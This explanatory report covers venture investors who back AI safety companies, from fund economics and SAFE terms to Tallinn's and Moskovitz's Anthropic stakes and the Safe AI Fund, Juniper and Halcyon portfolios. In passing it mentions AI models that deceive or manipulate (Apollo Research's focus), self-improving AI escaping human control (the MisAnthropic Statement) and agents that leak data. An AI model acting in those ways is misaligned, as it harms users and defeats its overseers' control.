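# Venture investors who back AI safety companies

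## How venture funding works and what makes an investor safety-focused

Safety-focused venture investors buy shares in AI companies at least partly because they fear what AI may do. Some invest as individuals, such as Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who bought stakes in the AI laboratories DeepMind and Anthropic. Others run funds. The Safe AI Fund, Juniper Ventures and Halcyon back young companies that sell safety and security products, while Lionheart Ventures and Mythos Ventures invest more widely. Supporters hope that business can pay for more safety work than charity can, but critics suspect that the money speeds up the technology these investors worry about. These investors use ordinary venture capital, and how it works determines much of what they can and can't do.

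### Funds, fees and rounds

A venture fund is a pool of money that buys shares in young private companies, in the hope that a few succeed greatly. The people and institutions that supply the money are called limited partners. According to staff at the SEC, the US securities regulator, the fund's adviser (the management firm) generally makes all the investment decisions, within the fund's stated strategy. The decision that matters for a limited partner who worries about AI is therefore which adviser to trust with the money. Under US law, a fund that admits investors below a high wealth threshold may have no more than 100 owners, or 250 if it raises at most $12 million, which keeps many funds small.

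The managers take a yearly fee and a share of any profit. Carta's *Fund Economics Report 2025* (2025) draws on some 2,000 private funds that use Carta's administration service. Among the venture funds, the median fee is 2% a year while the fund is investing, plus 20% of profits. On a $10 million fund, that is $200,000 a year, plus $2 million if the fund makes a $10 million profit. The managers put in little of the fund's money themselves (1.7% at the median), so any large payout they get comes from the profit share. Managers who care about safety have the same financial incentive to seek profit unless they write different terms for themselves.

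Startups raise money in instalments. Pre-seed money supports founders who may have little more than a prototype, a seed round pays for a first real product, and Series A and Series B rounds pay for growth once there are customers. At each round the company issues new shares, so the percentage that every existing owner holds goes down. This is dilution. Walker (2026), in *VC Startup Fundraising Benchmarks From 1000 Rounds*, gives medians for US-style software rounds over six months, and reckons that at least half of the companies are AI businesses:

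| Round | Money raised | Company valuation | Share of company sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | $4.1 million | $24.3 million | 18% |
| Series A | $14.4 million | $80 million | 18% |
| Series B | $25 million | $191 million | 12% |
| Series C | nearly $40 million | $391 million | under 10% |
| Series D | $63 million | $789 million | 8% |

A fund normally gets its money back only at an exit, when another company buys the startup or the startup lists its shares on a stock exchange. Anthropic, for example, listed on November 19, 2026. It raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and the market valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company* (2026). Very few exits are close to this size, and many startups never reach one.

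### What $100,000 buys

The Safe AI Fund's published terms are a good example because they are simple and the sums are small. McKay reported in *Former YC President, Geoff Ralston, Launches Fund for "Safe AI" Startups* that the fund would invest $100,000 in each company through a SAFE with a $10 million cap.

A SAFE, or simple agreement for future equity, is a contract in which an investor pays now for shares issued at a later funding round. It lets a very young company raise money without setting a share price. The two sides agree instead on a valuation cap, the highest company value at which the SAFE converts into shares. The cap sets the investor's minimum stake, since a lower price at the later round would mean more shares for the same money. Y Combinator, the startup school that Ralston once ran, introduced the contract in 2013. The SAFE converts automatically at the first priced round,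 according to Y Combinator's *SAFE User Guide*. If the company is sold before then, the holder gets its money back or what its shares would have fetched, whichever is larger. If the company shuts down, the holder can claim its money back only after creditors are paid, and a failed startup seldom has much left by then.

An investment of $100,000 on a $10 million cap buys 1% of a company only if the cap is "post-money", meaning that the $10 million already includes everything the company has raised on SAFEs. Under an older, pre-money cap, the fund would end up with about 0.91% if the company raised $1 million in total on the same terms. McKay did not say which kind of cap this is, but two directories, Superscout's *SAIF (Safe AI Fund)* and Granted, describe it as post-money, and Y Combinator's *Download the Safe* offers only post-money forms. The stake is therefore 1%.

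Suppose the company does well and raises three more rounds, each of which dilutes the fund's stake by 20%. The stake shrinks to 1% × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512%. If another company then buys the startup for $1 billion, the fund receives $5.12 million, about 51 times what it invested. Suppose too that the fund made 50 investments of the same size and the other 49 failed completely. It spent $5 million and got back $5.12 million, a gain of 2.4% before fees, probably over many years. After fees, the limited partners have lost money, because at 2% a year for five years, the managers would have had to raise about $5.56 million to invest $5 million.

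The dilution, sale price and failure rate here are all assumptions, some safer than others. Dilution of 20% a round is reasonable. With Walker's medians for seed, Series A and Series B, the remaining stake would be 0.59% instead of 0.512%, but those medians include only the shares sold to investors, and companies often set aside more shares for staff at the same time. In one of Y Combinator's illustrations, a Series A with a generous staff pool dilutes earlier holders by 39%.

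Venture investments fail less often than 49 times in 50. IMD's *Three key steps for CFOs in the AI era* cites data suggesting that 65% of venture deals return less than the investors put in. In the CFA Institute's *Three Levers That Drive VC Returns* (2026), Scott Shane, a professor of entrepreneurship, describes a typical portfolio of 100 equal investments: 60 return nothing, 25 return 1.8 times the money invested, ten return 5 times, four return 18 times and one returns 50 times. Shane puts the total return at 2.6 times the money invested, but the listed outcomes add up to 2.17 times. At 2.17 times, $5 million would come back as about $10.9 million.

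The sale price matters most. If the one survivor sells for $100 million, the fund receives $512,000 and loses about nine-tenths of its money. To triple the $5 million from a single winner, it would need a sale at about $2.9 billion. Venture funds therefore look for companies that could become enormous and accept that a great many will fail. *Performance Data and the ‘Babe Ruth’ Effect in Venture Capital* (Dixon, 2015) uses return data from an institution that had invested in hundreds of venture funds since 1985. About 6% of the investments produced about 60% of the returns, and the best funds lost money on a larger share of their deals than good funds did. Shane accepts that outliers dominate returns but doubts that anyone can learn to pick them, and thinks investors would do better to bargain harder over price and avoid the obvious losers.

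The same arithmetic applies to a safety fund. A tool that catches a dangerous flaw in AI systems may be well worth building even if it will only ever have thirty customers, but such a small market makes it a poor venture investment.

Grants can support projects that never have a customer, because a grant-maker expects no return and owns nothing afterwards. EA Funds, a charitable grant-maker, is launching a Transformative AI Fund and describes its funding as early-stage, fast and tolerant of failure. The AI Safety Fund, which leading AI developers and philanthropic partners set up in late 2023 with over $10 million, pays for research. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists a University of Illinois team that evaluates the cybersecurity risks of AI agents. The drawback of grants is that the money never comes back to fund the next project, whereas a venture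 fund that does well can raise another.

Some funding combines donation and investment. Donors on Manifund, a charitable funding platform, could use a standard SAFE to invest in Seldon Labs, which runs a training programme for AI security startups. Any returns go to the donor's Manifund balance.

### What an investor can influence

An early investor probably has the most influence when choosing which companies to fund. Before investing, a fund can ask what the product is for, or refuse. The Safe AI Fund, for instance, rules out fully autonomous weapons, according to Superscout. If a founder has no other offers, $100,000 may decide whether the company exists at all. But the fund has this influence only once. By the time the company raises a median seed round, $100,000 is about 2% of the total, and a threat to withhold it would not worry the founder.

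Small funds also offer advice. In *Accelerating Safely*, Ralston promises founders weekly office hours and help setting priorities, finding a market and raising seed capital. This advice is mostly commercial, though it may well keep a safety company alive. Founders can ignore it, and after a Series A, investors with larger stakes also advise them.

Investors usually gain formal power in priced rounds. Y Combinator says these rounds often come with board seats, vetoes and information rights, so a fund that holds only a SAFE typically has no vote and no board seat. The investor who leads a Series A usually gets a seat, and with it a vote on matters such as who runs the company. A board observer can attend meetings and argue but can't vote. Later rounds weaken earlier investors' positions. New lead investors want their own seats, which leaves each earlier director with a smaller share of the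 board, and an investor putting in $25 million can insist that earlier shareholders give up their vetoes first.

An investor can keep its percentage of a company by buying enough shares in later rounds. Y Combinator's optional side letter gives a SAFE holder the right to do this in the round in which the SAFE converts. Holding 1% through median seed, Series A and Series B rounds would cost about $435,000, more than four times the original investment, and the side letter covers only the first of those rounds. A fund with 50 companies can afford to do this for a few of them, and it will naturally choose the ones that are making money.

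A company's legal form can outlast an investor's influence because it does not weaken as the investor's percentage stake shrinks. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' returns. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its listing, says that Delaware law requires the company, as a public benefit corporation, to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and its stated purpose, which is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The law does not fix how much weight each should get. Shareholders can sue to enforce this duty only if together they hold at least 2% of the shares or, once the company is listed, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. The Safe AI Fund's 1% stake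 would not meet the 2% threshold on its own.

Founders can also design the share structure so that investors have little voting power, however much they own. At Anthropic, a single special share gives a company formed by the co-founders 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, generally elects a majority of the board. Ordinary Class A shares carry one vote each, while Class N shares, held mostly by business partners, carry none unless the law requires it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely, and that together with the employees they can overrule the trust. Such a structure can protect a safety mission from impatient shareholders, but it also shuts out shareholders who are worried about safety.

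### Two theses about where the money should go

An investor who wants AI to go well and has only these means of influence can use them on the companies building the most powerful systems or on other companies.

Tallinn invested directly in frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable AI models. "My philosophy has been that I want to displace money that doesn't care," he told the news site Semafor (*The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*, 2023). The reasoning is that a promising laboratory will find money somewhere, so its shares are better held by someone who will use them to press for caution. This works only if the laboratory had other willing investors, since otherwise the money simply helps it grow, and if the shareholder has some way to press. The second condition is harder to keep meeting, because a laboratory that succeeds will raise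 huge sums from other people.

Ralston's plan is to make safety itself the product, through AI assurance companies that test, secure, monitor, certify or insure AI systems. *How profits can drive AI safety* compares them to the cybersecurity industry, now worth about $300 billion, which Ralston says made the internet economy possible because customers could trust it. An investor in such a company needs less control over it, at least at first, because the founders already want to build what the investor wants built. But the plan works only if customers will pay for products that address the dangers that worry the investor. Ralston grants that this will not always happen. He lists misaligned systems that threaten human existence, and authoritarian rule made permanent by surveillance, among the dangers "unlikely to yield to purely profit-driven solutions", and he wants public money and international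 cooperation for those. People disagree about whether the need for returns also distorts the safety work that investors do fund.

Some funds own a small stake in an AI laboratory as well as shares in startups that hope to sell to it, so they stand to gain from both the laboratory's growth and the market for keeping it in check.

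## Buying stakes in AI laboratories to influence them

Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, both bought early stakes in Anthropic because they worried about AI. The shares became worth billions. Evidence that the stakes gave them influence over the company is much harder to find, and by the end of 2026 both men were saying publicly that Anthropic and its rivals were moving too fast.

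### Why Tallinn invested

Tallinn became interested in AI safety through the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and was warning about advanced AI early on. In a 2026 interview with Steve Hsu, a physicist who hosts the podcast *Manifold*, Tallinn recalled emailing Yudkowsky because he couldn't read the essays as fast as Yudkowsky could write them. The two talked for four hours in an airport restaurant in March 2009. According to Semafor, Tallinn had been a sceptic until then. By 2023 he had invested more than $100 million in more than 100 startups in the hope of steering AI towards safety.

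Besides displacing "money that doesn't care", Tallinn wanted the founders to listen to him. These aims conflict, because a laboratory with plenty of other offers has little reason to listen to any one investor. If the laboratory needs the money, the investor has more leverage but also more responsibility for what it builds. An investor worried about speeding up AI development should therefore keep the stake small and accept that it may buy little more than some conversations.

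Tallinn offered to pay for safety research at OpenAI and met regularly with people there, including Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, but in the end he put no money in.

### A small stake in DeepMind

According to Tallinn, his fund invested in DeepMind's Series B and Series C and ended up with about 1% of the company. He has corrected accounts that say he joined the investor Peter Thiel in the first round, explaining that his fund did not take part in the Series A. He also sat on DeepMind's board, which probably gave him a better chance to be heard than his shares did.

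A 1% stake bought in later rounds is about as close as an investor can get to having a voice in a laboratory without speeding up its work much. That voice didn't last at DeepMind, which answered to Google after Google bought it in 2014. Tallinn still has a lot of respect for DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis, whom he has known since about 2011, but he told Hsu he was pretty sure that much of Hassabis's effort now goes into navigating Google's internal politics. Even a founder who shares an investor's worries may not be free to act on them once somebody else owns the company.

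### Leading Anthropic's Series A

Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI partly because they thought it paid too little attention to safety. They founded Anthropic, and in 2021 Tallinn led its $124 million Series A.

Accounts differ on whether Tallinn or Amodei made contact first. Semafor reported that Tallinn heard Amodei was leaving and contacted him immediately. According to Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026), a Russian-language summary of a Forbes article, Amodei was looking for investors in early 2021 and approached Tallinn among others. The accounts could both be true if they describe different moments. Tallinn looks easier to replace in the second account, because Amodei was also talking to other potential investors.

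Tallinn contributed only part of the $124 million round, but leading it is hard to describe as staying small. The round was nearly nine times the size of the median Series A in Walker's 2026 figures. The lead investor also usually negotiates the price and terms, and other investors take the lead's commitment as a sign that the company is worth backing. This was the wrong role for a safety-minded investor who wanted to avoid accelerating a laboratory.

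Tallinn told Semafor that it was great to have a safety-focused company but that "this is proliferation", because one more competitor could make everyone go faster. He invested anyway, which suggests that he thought a careful laboratory was worth some extra competition.

Rather than take a board seat himself, Tallinn argued for Luke Muehlhauser, a former executive director of MIRI who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Tallinn wanted "a good representative of the things that I'm worried about", and a board seat would give that representative more formal power than an observer has. Tallinn himself appears to be an observer. Hsu said in 2026 that he thought Tallinn had a permanent observer seat on the board, and Tallinn did not correct him.

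### "Plan A failed"

By April 2023 Tallinn had given up on the strategy. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit he co-founded, had just published an open letter asking laboratories to pause development of their most powerful systems for six months. Neither Anthropic nor the other laboratories he had funded signed it. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's co-founders, said the company has a policy of not signing petitions.

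"Plan A failed," Tallinn told Semafor. He complained that people in the industry worried in private but avoided doing anything about it in public. He still considered Anthropic far more safety-conscious than any other laboratory he had seen, but he wasn't sure that Anthropic, or anyone, should be building such systems. He wanted governments to cap the computing power used to train them.

He later told Hsu that the letter's organisers chose a six-month deadline partly to make it obvious that no pause was feasible without government intervention, which makes the laboratories' refusal less surprising. In his view, AI companies have had very little free will, because they have had to release their best model as quickly as possible to keep revenue and investment coming in, and a company that held back would fall behind. If he is right, an investor achieves little by persuading a chief executive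 that AI is dangerous, since the chief executive may already have agreed.

Tallinn's investments are also now small compared with spending on AI. He put spending on AI infrastructure at roughly $1 trillion a year in 2026, and spending on safety at less than $1 billion. The $100 million he had invested by 2023 is 0.01% of $1 trillion.

He said that as Anthropic and its board grew, each individual stakeholder came to have "less and less voice". He also finds it hard to follow the company's decisions from Estonia, where he lives, because they are made so quickly. A fund such as Lionheart Ventures, which also holds Anthropic shares, is unlikely to have more influence than he does, since he led the Series A.

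Tallinn, an early backer of Anthropic, spent some years talking to legislators but made little progress with the current US administration, and now mostly tries to build public demand for rules. In December 2026 he told the BBC that he expected "extinction in the next few years" if humans did not keep AI under control. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training*, reports that he wants training to stop, although current models could stay in use during a moratorium. He called the Trump administration's decision to stop the public release of one of Anthropic's most advanced models a step in the right direction.

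### Moskovitz gives his stake away

Moskovitz donated to OpenAI early on, but fell out with its leaders as it became more of a business. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, were then among the earliest investors in Anthropic, which was supposed to be different, and he became a board observer there.

In early 2025 Moskovitz and Tuna transferred their whole stake in Anthropic to a nonprofit so that they would not personally profit from selling it. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) reproduces a New York Times article in which the couple's spokesman confirmed the transfer but declined to name the nonprofit. On the day Anthropic went public, Moskovitz said that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and every other frontier company should slow down.

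By giving his Anthropic shares to a nonprofit, Moskovitz answered the charge that he was motivated by money. The gift does less to resolve the underlying conflict of interest, because the nonprofit will have more to spend if Anthropic's share price rises. Moskovitz is also the largest funder of AI safety nonprofits, and many people in that field fear that stock market expectations will push safety aside at Anthropic. That makes it awkward that he held billions of dollars' worth of the company's shares, even if he no longer does.

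### The listing and what the stakes are worth

Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the SEC, the first formal step towards a listing. The company was worth $965 billion at the time, according to *Top analyst sees 'opening of the floodgates for the IPO market'* (O'Brien, 2026). Days later, DW reported, Amodei said that people might lose control of AI and urged the whole industry to pause, but the listing went ahead.

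Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, and they closed at around $97 on the first day, November 19. It raised $81.3 billion at first and about $93.5 billion after the banks running the sale bought extra shares, roughly 750 times the Series A that Tallinn led. By the next afternoon the price had fallen to $85, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO*, valued the company at about $1.1 trillion. Scripps News gave $1.5 trillion for the first day. The fall in price explains only part of that gap, and the two outlets probably counted the shares differently.

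The New York Times said only that Moskovitz's former stake would be worth billions. The figures for Tallinn cover everything he owns. Anthropic's listing raised his estimated fortune to €15.5 billion, from €10.3 billion a few months before, according to *Состояние Яана Таллинна превысило 15 млрд евро благодаря IPO Anthropic* (2026), a report in the Russian-language Estonian business paper Деловые ведомости. Most of that fortune is in Anthropic, according to the rich-list compilers at Äripäev, an Estonian business daily. Even if all of it were in Anthropic shares, he would own less than 2% of the company, which is worth $1.1 trillion.

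Amazon and Google own far more. Quiroz-Gutierrez put their combined stakes at about $316 billion, more than a quarter of the company. No venture firm holds more than 5%. Since the founders control just over half the votes, any influence a shareholder in Tallinn's position has must come from persuasion.

Tallinn's wealth may matter more than his shares. He spends his own money on trying to slow AI down, and he has more to spend when Anthropic's value rises, so part of the campaign to restrain the laboratories depends on the value of one of them. To his credit, he calls for a halt to training even though it could cost him a fortune. But a moratorium that left current models on sale might also serve his financial interest by protecting the companies that already have the best ones. According to Dina, the BBC noted a similar suspicion about the industry, that the biggest developers ask for rules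 in order to protect their lead.

### Has an investor changed a laboratory's decision?

No published account traces a decision at DeepMind or Anthropic to pressure from a safety-minded investor. A few decisions might be attributed to such pressure, but the evidence for each is weak.

The most promising case is Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude Mythos, a very capable model. The model is unconnected with Mythos Ventures, the fund that Tallinn's investment firm Metaplanet backs. Tallinn called the delay the first serious counterexample to his view that AI companies will not regulate themselves. When Hsu asked whether he had played a part in it, Tallinn replied, "Not directly," and explained that individual stakeholders now have little say.

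An earlier case is the first version of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Tallinn told Semafor that the company could have released it much sooner but waited to deal with safety concerns. He praised the decision and claimed no credit for it. Amodei's call for a pause in 2026 was close to what Tallinn had wanted in 2023, but Amodei was worried about AI before he had any investors.

It is generally hard to credit investors for a company's caution. Tallinn and Moskovitz chose a company whose founders already shared many of their fears, so it would probably have made some careful decisions even if neither man had ever spoken to the founders. Muehlhauser's candidacy for the board is better evidence of an attempt to influence the company, because Tallinn wanted a particular person to have a vote. But no one has shown that this changed any decision.

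Other decisions suggest that investors' influence was limited. Anthropic did not sign the 2023 letter, and in February 2026, according to its critics, it dropped its commitments to pause on its own if its models became too dangerous. If safety-minded shareholders objected, they didn't prevent it. They may have won arguments in private that nobody has reported, but Tallinn, who would know about his own, said that Plan A had failed.

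### Did their money speed up the race?

Critics within the AI safety community say that safety-minded people did worse than waste their effort by helping to start another competitor, and not only with money. Prominent figures encouraged engineers to apply to Anthropic, and 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, recommended jobs there. These endorsements gave the new company a reputation it could not have bought, and talented staff who might have avoided an ordinary AI startup.

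The founders' history was also public. Amodei had co-led the OpenAI team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that came before ChatGPT. Four of Anthropic's seven co-founders had written OpenAI's paper on scaling laws, which showed how language models improve predictably with more data, computing power and size. Anyone who invested in this group was backing some of the people best able to build powerful models quickly. Anthropic began with internal research and cautious demonstrations, and later sold its models to businesses and the military.

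The day before the listing, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published the MisAnthropic Statement, whose signatories call Anthropic "not a safe AI company". They accuse it of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such systems could escape human control, and of using its reputation for safety to court investors, staff and the public. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) lists the Center's further charges that Anthropic presented self-improving AI to stock market investors as a core advantage, weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy (its own rules for handling dangerous capabilities), and lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

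The signatories are a strange mix, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the law professor Lawrence Lessig and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. They can't all object to Anthropic for the same reason, since Verdon presumably doesn't think it moves too quickly. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, who is part of Tallinn's own circle, also signed. Tallinn was on the board of the Center for AI Safety in July 2024, according to Estonian World's *Estonian tech pioneer Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list*.

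Defenders of the investment reply that Anthropic would have found the money anyway. This is clearly true for recent years. Google put in $300 million by early 2023, Lightspeed Venture Partners led a $3.5 billion round in March 2025, and Quiroz-Gutierrez counts more than 400 venture investors in all. If Tallinn had sold his entire stake in 2024, it would have had little effect on the company.

The Series A is a harder case because it came before ChatGPT. The journalist Karen Hao, who has written a book about OpenAI, concluded that even in Silicon Valley, other companies and investors did not invest heavily in scaling until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Google's leaders rejected a plan to pool their computing power for one giant model, and Meta's were not interested. The newsletter essay *the 2tn moral machine*, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, names another rich backer, former Google chief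 executive Eric Schmidt, as an early investor. Anthropic would therefore probably have raised some money without Tallinn, but this does not show that anyone else would have led a $124 million round at that point. A smaller or later round could have slowed the company down.

How much this matters depends on what the founders would have done instead. They were unlikely to give up AI, and some might have stayed at OpenAI and made it stronger. Tallinn's money can't have caused the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, which was finished before he invested. OpenAI set off the boom with ChatGPT while Anthropic was still holding Claude back. If the Series A sped up AI, it probably did so mainly later, once Anthropic had become a rival that other laboratories had to keep up with.

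Anthropic's defenders also argue that it is more careful than its competitors. Tallinn thought so in 2023, although he was hardly a neutral judge, and he hopes that one company's restraint will reduce the pressure on the others. This would work only if the other laboratories respond to Anthropic's caution at least as strongly as they respond to its products. The Mythos delay is the defenders' best example of this caution, but one delayed release is weak evidence of how a whole industry behaves.

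## Funds that back safety companies, and what they have bought

The safety-focused funds mostly back companies far smaller than DeepMind or Anthropic. Most public information about the Safe AI Fund, Juniper Ventures, Halcyon, Seldon Labs, Mythos Ventures and Lionheart Ventures comes from the investors themselves.

How much of each portfolio counts as safety work depends on the definition. If a safety company is one whose main business is AI assurance or research on understanding and controlling AI systems, then companies that use AI to fight ordinary hackers don't count, and neither do frontier laboratories, even careful ones.

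| Investor | Led by | Known size | Usual investment | Named companies that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe AI Fund | Geoff Ralston | unknown | $100,000 | 6 of 10 |
| Juniper Ventures | Nick Fitz, Griff Bohm | unknown | unknown | 8 of 12 |
| Halcyon | Mike McCormick | unknown | unknown | 6 of 8 |
| Seldon Labs | Esben Kran, Finn Metz | unknown | up to $500,000 | 2 of 3 |
| Mythos Ventures | Vishal Maini | $14 million (first fund) | $100,000 to $1 million | 1 of 4 |
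| Lionheart Ventures | David Langer | unknown | unknown | unclear |

These counts are rough. They weight every company equally, regardless of how much money it received, and they probably overstate the funds' focus on safety, because funds have good reason to publicise their most safety-minded holdings. Some of the names come only from investor directories, which contain mistakes. Superscout, for example, lists the Safe AI Fund as typically leading investment rounds, but it would be hard to lead a round with $100,000. Juniper is especially easy to confuse with the unrelated investment arm of the same name that the network equipment maker Juniper Networks describes in *Juniper Ventures*.

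### The Safe AI Fund

Ralston was president of Y Combinator from 2019 to 2022. Before that, he helped build Yahoo! Mail and ran Lala, which Apple bought in 2009. He has personally invested in more than 100 companies, according to *Geoff Ralston*, a profile by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

Ralston defines safety very broadly, as he admits in TechCrunch's *Former Y Combinator president Geoff Ralston launches new AI 'safety' fund*. In his launch post, he asked for companies that would improve information security, make AI models easier to interpret, or give early warning of new pathogens. He also wanted "superhuman forecasting tools" and better tools for negotiating trade deals and treaties. Good forecasts might help governments prepare for dangerous AI, but hedge funds would be at least as keen to buy them. He won't fund fully autonomous weapons, but that excludes very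 few of the startups likely to approach a safety fund.

Ralston has named three of his investments:

- Lucid Computing provides cryptographic proof of where an AI model is running. A company that must keep its data in one country could use this, and so perhaps could a government that wants to know where powerful chips have ended up.
- The AI Underwriting Company develops insurance standards for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.
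- Chimera Cybersecurity uses AI to defend small businesses against digital attacks. It protects people from hackers, so it falls outside the definition above.

He says the fund has also backed companies working on biological threats, identity checks, fact verification and data centre security.

Superscout lists seven more holdings. AgentHub tests AI agents in simulations, Astha AI controls what agents can access, and Mission Control AI makes tools for governing "synthetic workers". Archia, which works on trustworthy agents, is hard to classify because its description is so short. NewsGuard rates the reliability of information, and SureMark protects people from deepfakes. Both deal with what AI and its users produce, so they don't count as AI safety companies either.

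The seventh is Goodfire, which studies how AI models work internally. Goodfire had raised $7 million by August 2024, and Ralston didn't open his fund until April 2025, so he is very unlikely to have invested at the fund's usual $10 million valuation cap. If the listing is right, he must have paid a higher price or acquired the shares another way.

McKay reported that Ralston coaches founders who want to apply to Y Combinator. Ralston also introduces them to AI investors and large companies, according to a listing for the *Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund*. A company that does well will therefore soon have owners who made no promise to care about safety.

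### Juniper Ventures

Juniper, a San Francisco firm, launched its first fund in 2024. Bohm has founded three businesses and sold two. Fitz co-founded Momentum, an AI company that helped charities deal with their donors, and sold it in 2025.

DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, has invested $2.5 million in Juniper's second fund after working with the firm for six months. Because DNV sells assurance, Juniper's startups could become its suppliers or competitors, which gives it a commercial reason to invest whether or not it worries about extreme risks from AI.

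The second fund's first three investments were Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive or manipulative behaviour in AI models; Alien Labs, which verifies the identity of people and AI agents; and Workshop Labs, which builds private AI systems for people with sensitive data. Apollo clearly counts as a safety company. The other two are debatable, since they mainly protect users' identities and data, and are not in the table.

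Superscout lists 12 holdings in all. Besides these three, they include Goodfire, Lucid and the AI Underwriting Company. Haize Labs and Gray Swan attack AI models to find their weaknesses, Andon Labs tests how well AI agents run a business, and Softmax researches alignment, the problem of making AI systems' goals match people's. Musubi Labs makes content moderation software and FutureSearch makes forecasting tools, so both are further from safety.

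Juniper's own definition of AI assurance is wider still. MATS's *Juniper Ventures*, which describes the firm's mentoring programme, divides the field into six layers:

| Layer | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Hardware | energy, hardware, physical networking |
| Cloud | computing power, security, audits |
| Model | data, evaluations, interpretability |
| Runtime | running models, guardrails, monitoring |
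| Distribution | authentication, agents, integrations |
| Governance | compliance, insurance, policy |

Audits and guardrails are obviously safety products. But every AI company needs more energy and computing power, and a startup that supplied them could speed up AI development without making it safer. None of Juniper's 12 named companies only supplies power or computing, but the definition would let the firm invest in one that does and still call itself an assurance investor.

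Juniper also forecast that sales of AI assurance technology would grow from $1.6 billion in 2023 to $276 billion in 2030. The forecast spread after *Assuring growth* (Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways, 2024) used it to argue that the British government should support the industry. If Britain won the same share of this market as it has of cybersecurity, about 8.5%, its companies would earn almost $24 billion a year.

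To get there, the market would have to more than double every year for seven years. At a steady growth rate, it would reach about $14.5 billion in 2026, and by 2030 it would be nearly as large as Ralston's figure for the whole cybersecurity industry today. This is possible, because sales of AI itself have grown very fast, but Juniper is not a neutral forecaster, since it raises money from people who need to believe the market will be huge.

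The broad definition also makes the number bigger. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways took it from Juniper, and their examples include data encryption, software that spots copyright violations, and software that monitors the temperature of computer hardware. Companies could spend a lot on these while doing very little to check whether an AI model is deceiving them.

The forecast also depends on whether governments adopt mandatory safety standards, since the sales may never happen without them. The two researchers said that demand for some of these technologies was weak and that uncertainty about future rules made it hard for companies to plan. They wanted mandatory standards partly because companies would then have to buy assurance products.

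### Halcyon

McCormick was a partner at GPV, a large San Francisco venture firm, until 2022. He said in The Delphi Podcast's *Mike McCormick* that he left partly because he thought venture capital was too narrow a tool. He also wanted to fund research, policy work and public communication, which rarely make a profit, so he started Halcyon as a nonprofit and added a venture fund later.

Halcyon's nonprofit finds successful people who are worried about AI and helps them change careers. McCormick thinks that a 40-year-old who has run a large company may feel out of place at an AI safety conference full of 23-year-olds and may drift away. Halcyon introduces such people to each other, and sometimes pays them while they decide what to do. Most people it helps never receive a grant, because they are already well off or can change jobs quickly.

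Goodfire is his best example. Eric Ho was running RippleMatch, a company backed by Goldman Sachs, when he became worried about AI. Halcyon gave grants to Ho and a colleague so they could quit, then took them to a retreat where they met leading researchers. They settled on interpretability and founded Goodfire, and Halcyon invested in its seed round. Anthropic and the venture firms Menlo and Lightspeed invested in a later, much larger round.

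The grants may well have made more difference than the investment. They paid for a period when there was no company to invest in, whereas Goodfire's seed round attracted several other investors. Ho had already built a business and might have made the move without help, but at greater personal risk. The Network Search's *Mike Mccormick*, a copy of his online profile, dates the present fund to 2025, so the seed investment seems to have come from outside it.

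Halcyon also gave a career grant to Rune Kvist, who co-founded the AI Underwriting Company. Its customers are fast-growing startups that want to sell AI agents to very large companies. The large companies hesitate because an agent might leak data or misstate company policy to a customer, who could then sue. The startup can reassure them by selling insurance with the agent. The insurer has to measure the risk to set a price, and it can require safety improvements in return for cover. McCormick compares this to car insurers, who he says pushed manufacturers to install seat belts. The comparison works best for frequent accidents that an insurer can afford to cover, since no insurer could pay for a catastrophe that destroyed its customers.

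About a quarter to a third of the fund's investments had come through career grants by the time of the interview. The fund also backs companies it had no part in starting. In January 2026 it joined a €3.6 million round for the British cybersecurity company Asymmetric Security (Tech.eu, 2026). Another holding is building very secure data centres, but McCormick would not name it. The Network Search also lists Gray Swan, Softmax, Lucid, Haize Labs and Musubi, but its list mixes the fund's investments with earlier ones. Granted puts the portfolio at 13 or more companies, so at least five are not named in these sources.

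McCormick cares most about why founders want to start a company. He looks for people who see AI security as their life's work and avoids those who have merely spotted a growing market. This might reduce mission drift, but motives are hard to check because a founder can easily learn what a safety investor wants to hear.

Unlike Tallinn, McCormick thinks a pause in AI development is infeasible, because he doubts that China would join. At a retreat for about 20 leaders in AI and AI security, Halcyon asked people to position themselves in a room according to whether they wanted AI development to be faster or slower, and more or less centralised. McCormick says his own position shifts, so he tries to fund things that would be useful in every case. Protection against pandemics is one, and MATS's *Ross Matican & Mike McCormick (Halcyon Futures)* lists biosecurity alongside AI safety and critical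 cybersecurity as Halcyon's main areas. The nonprofit also works on stockpiling protective equipment.

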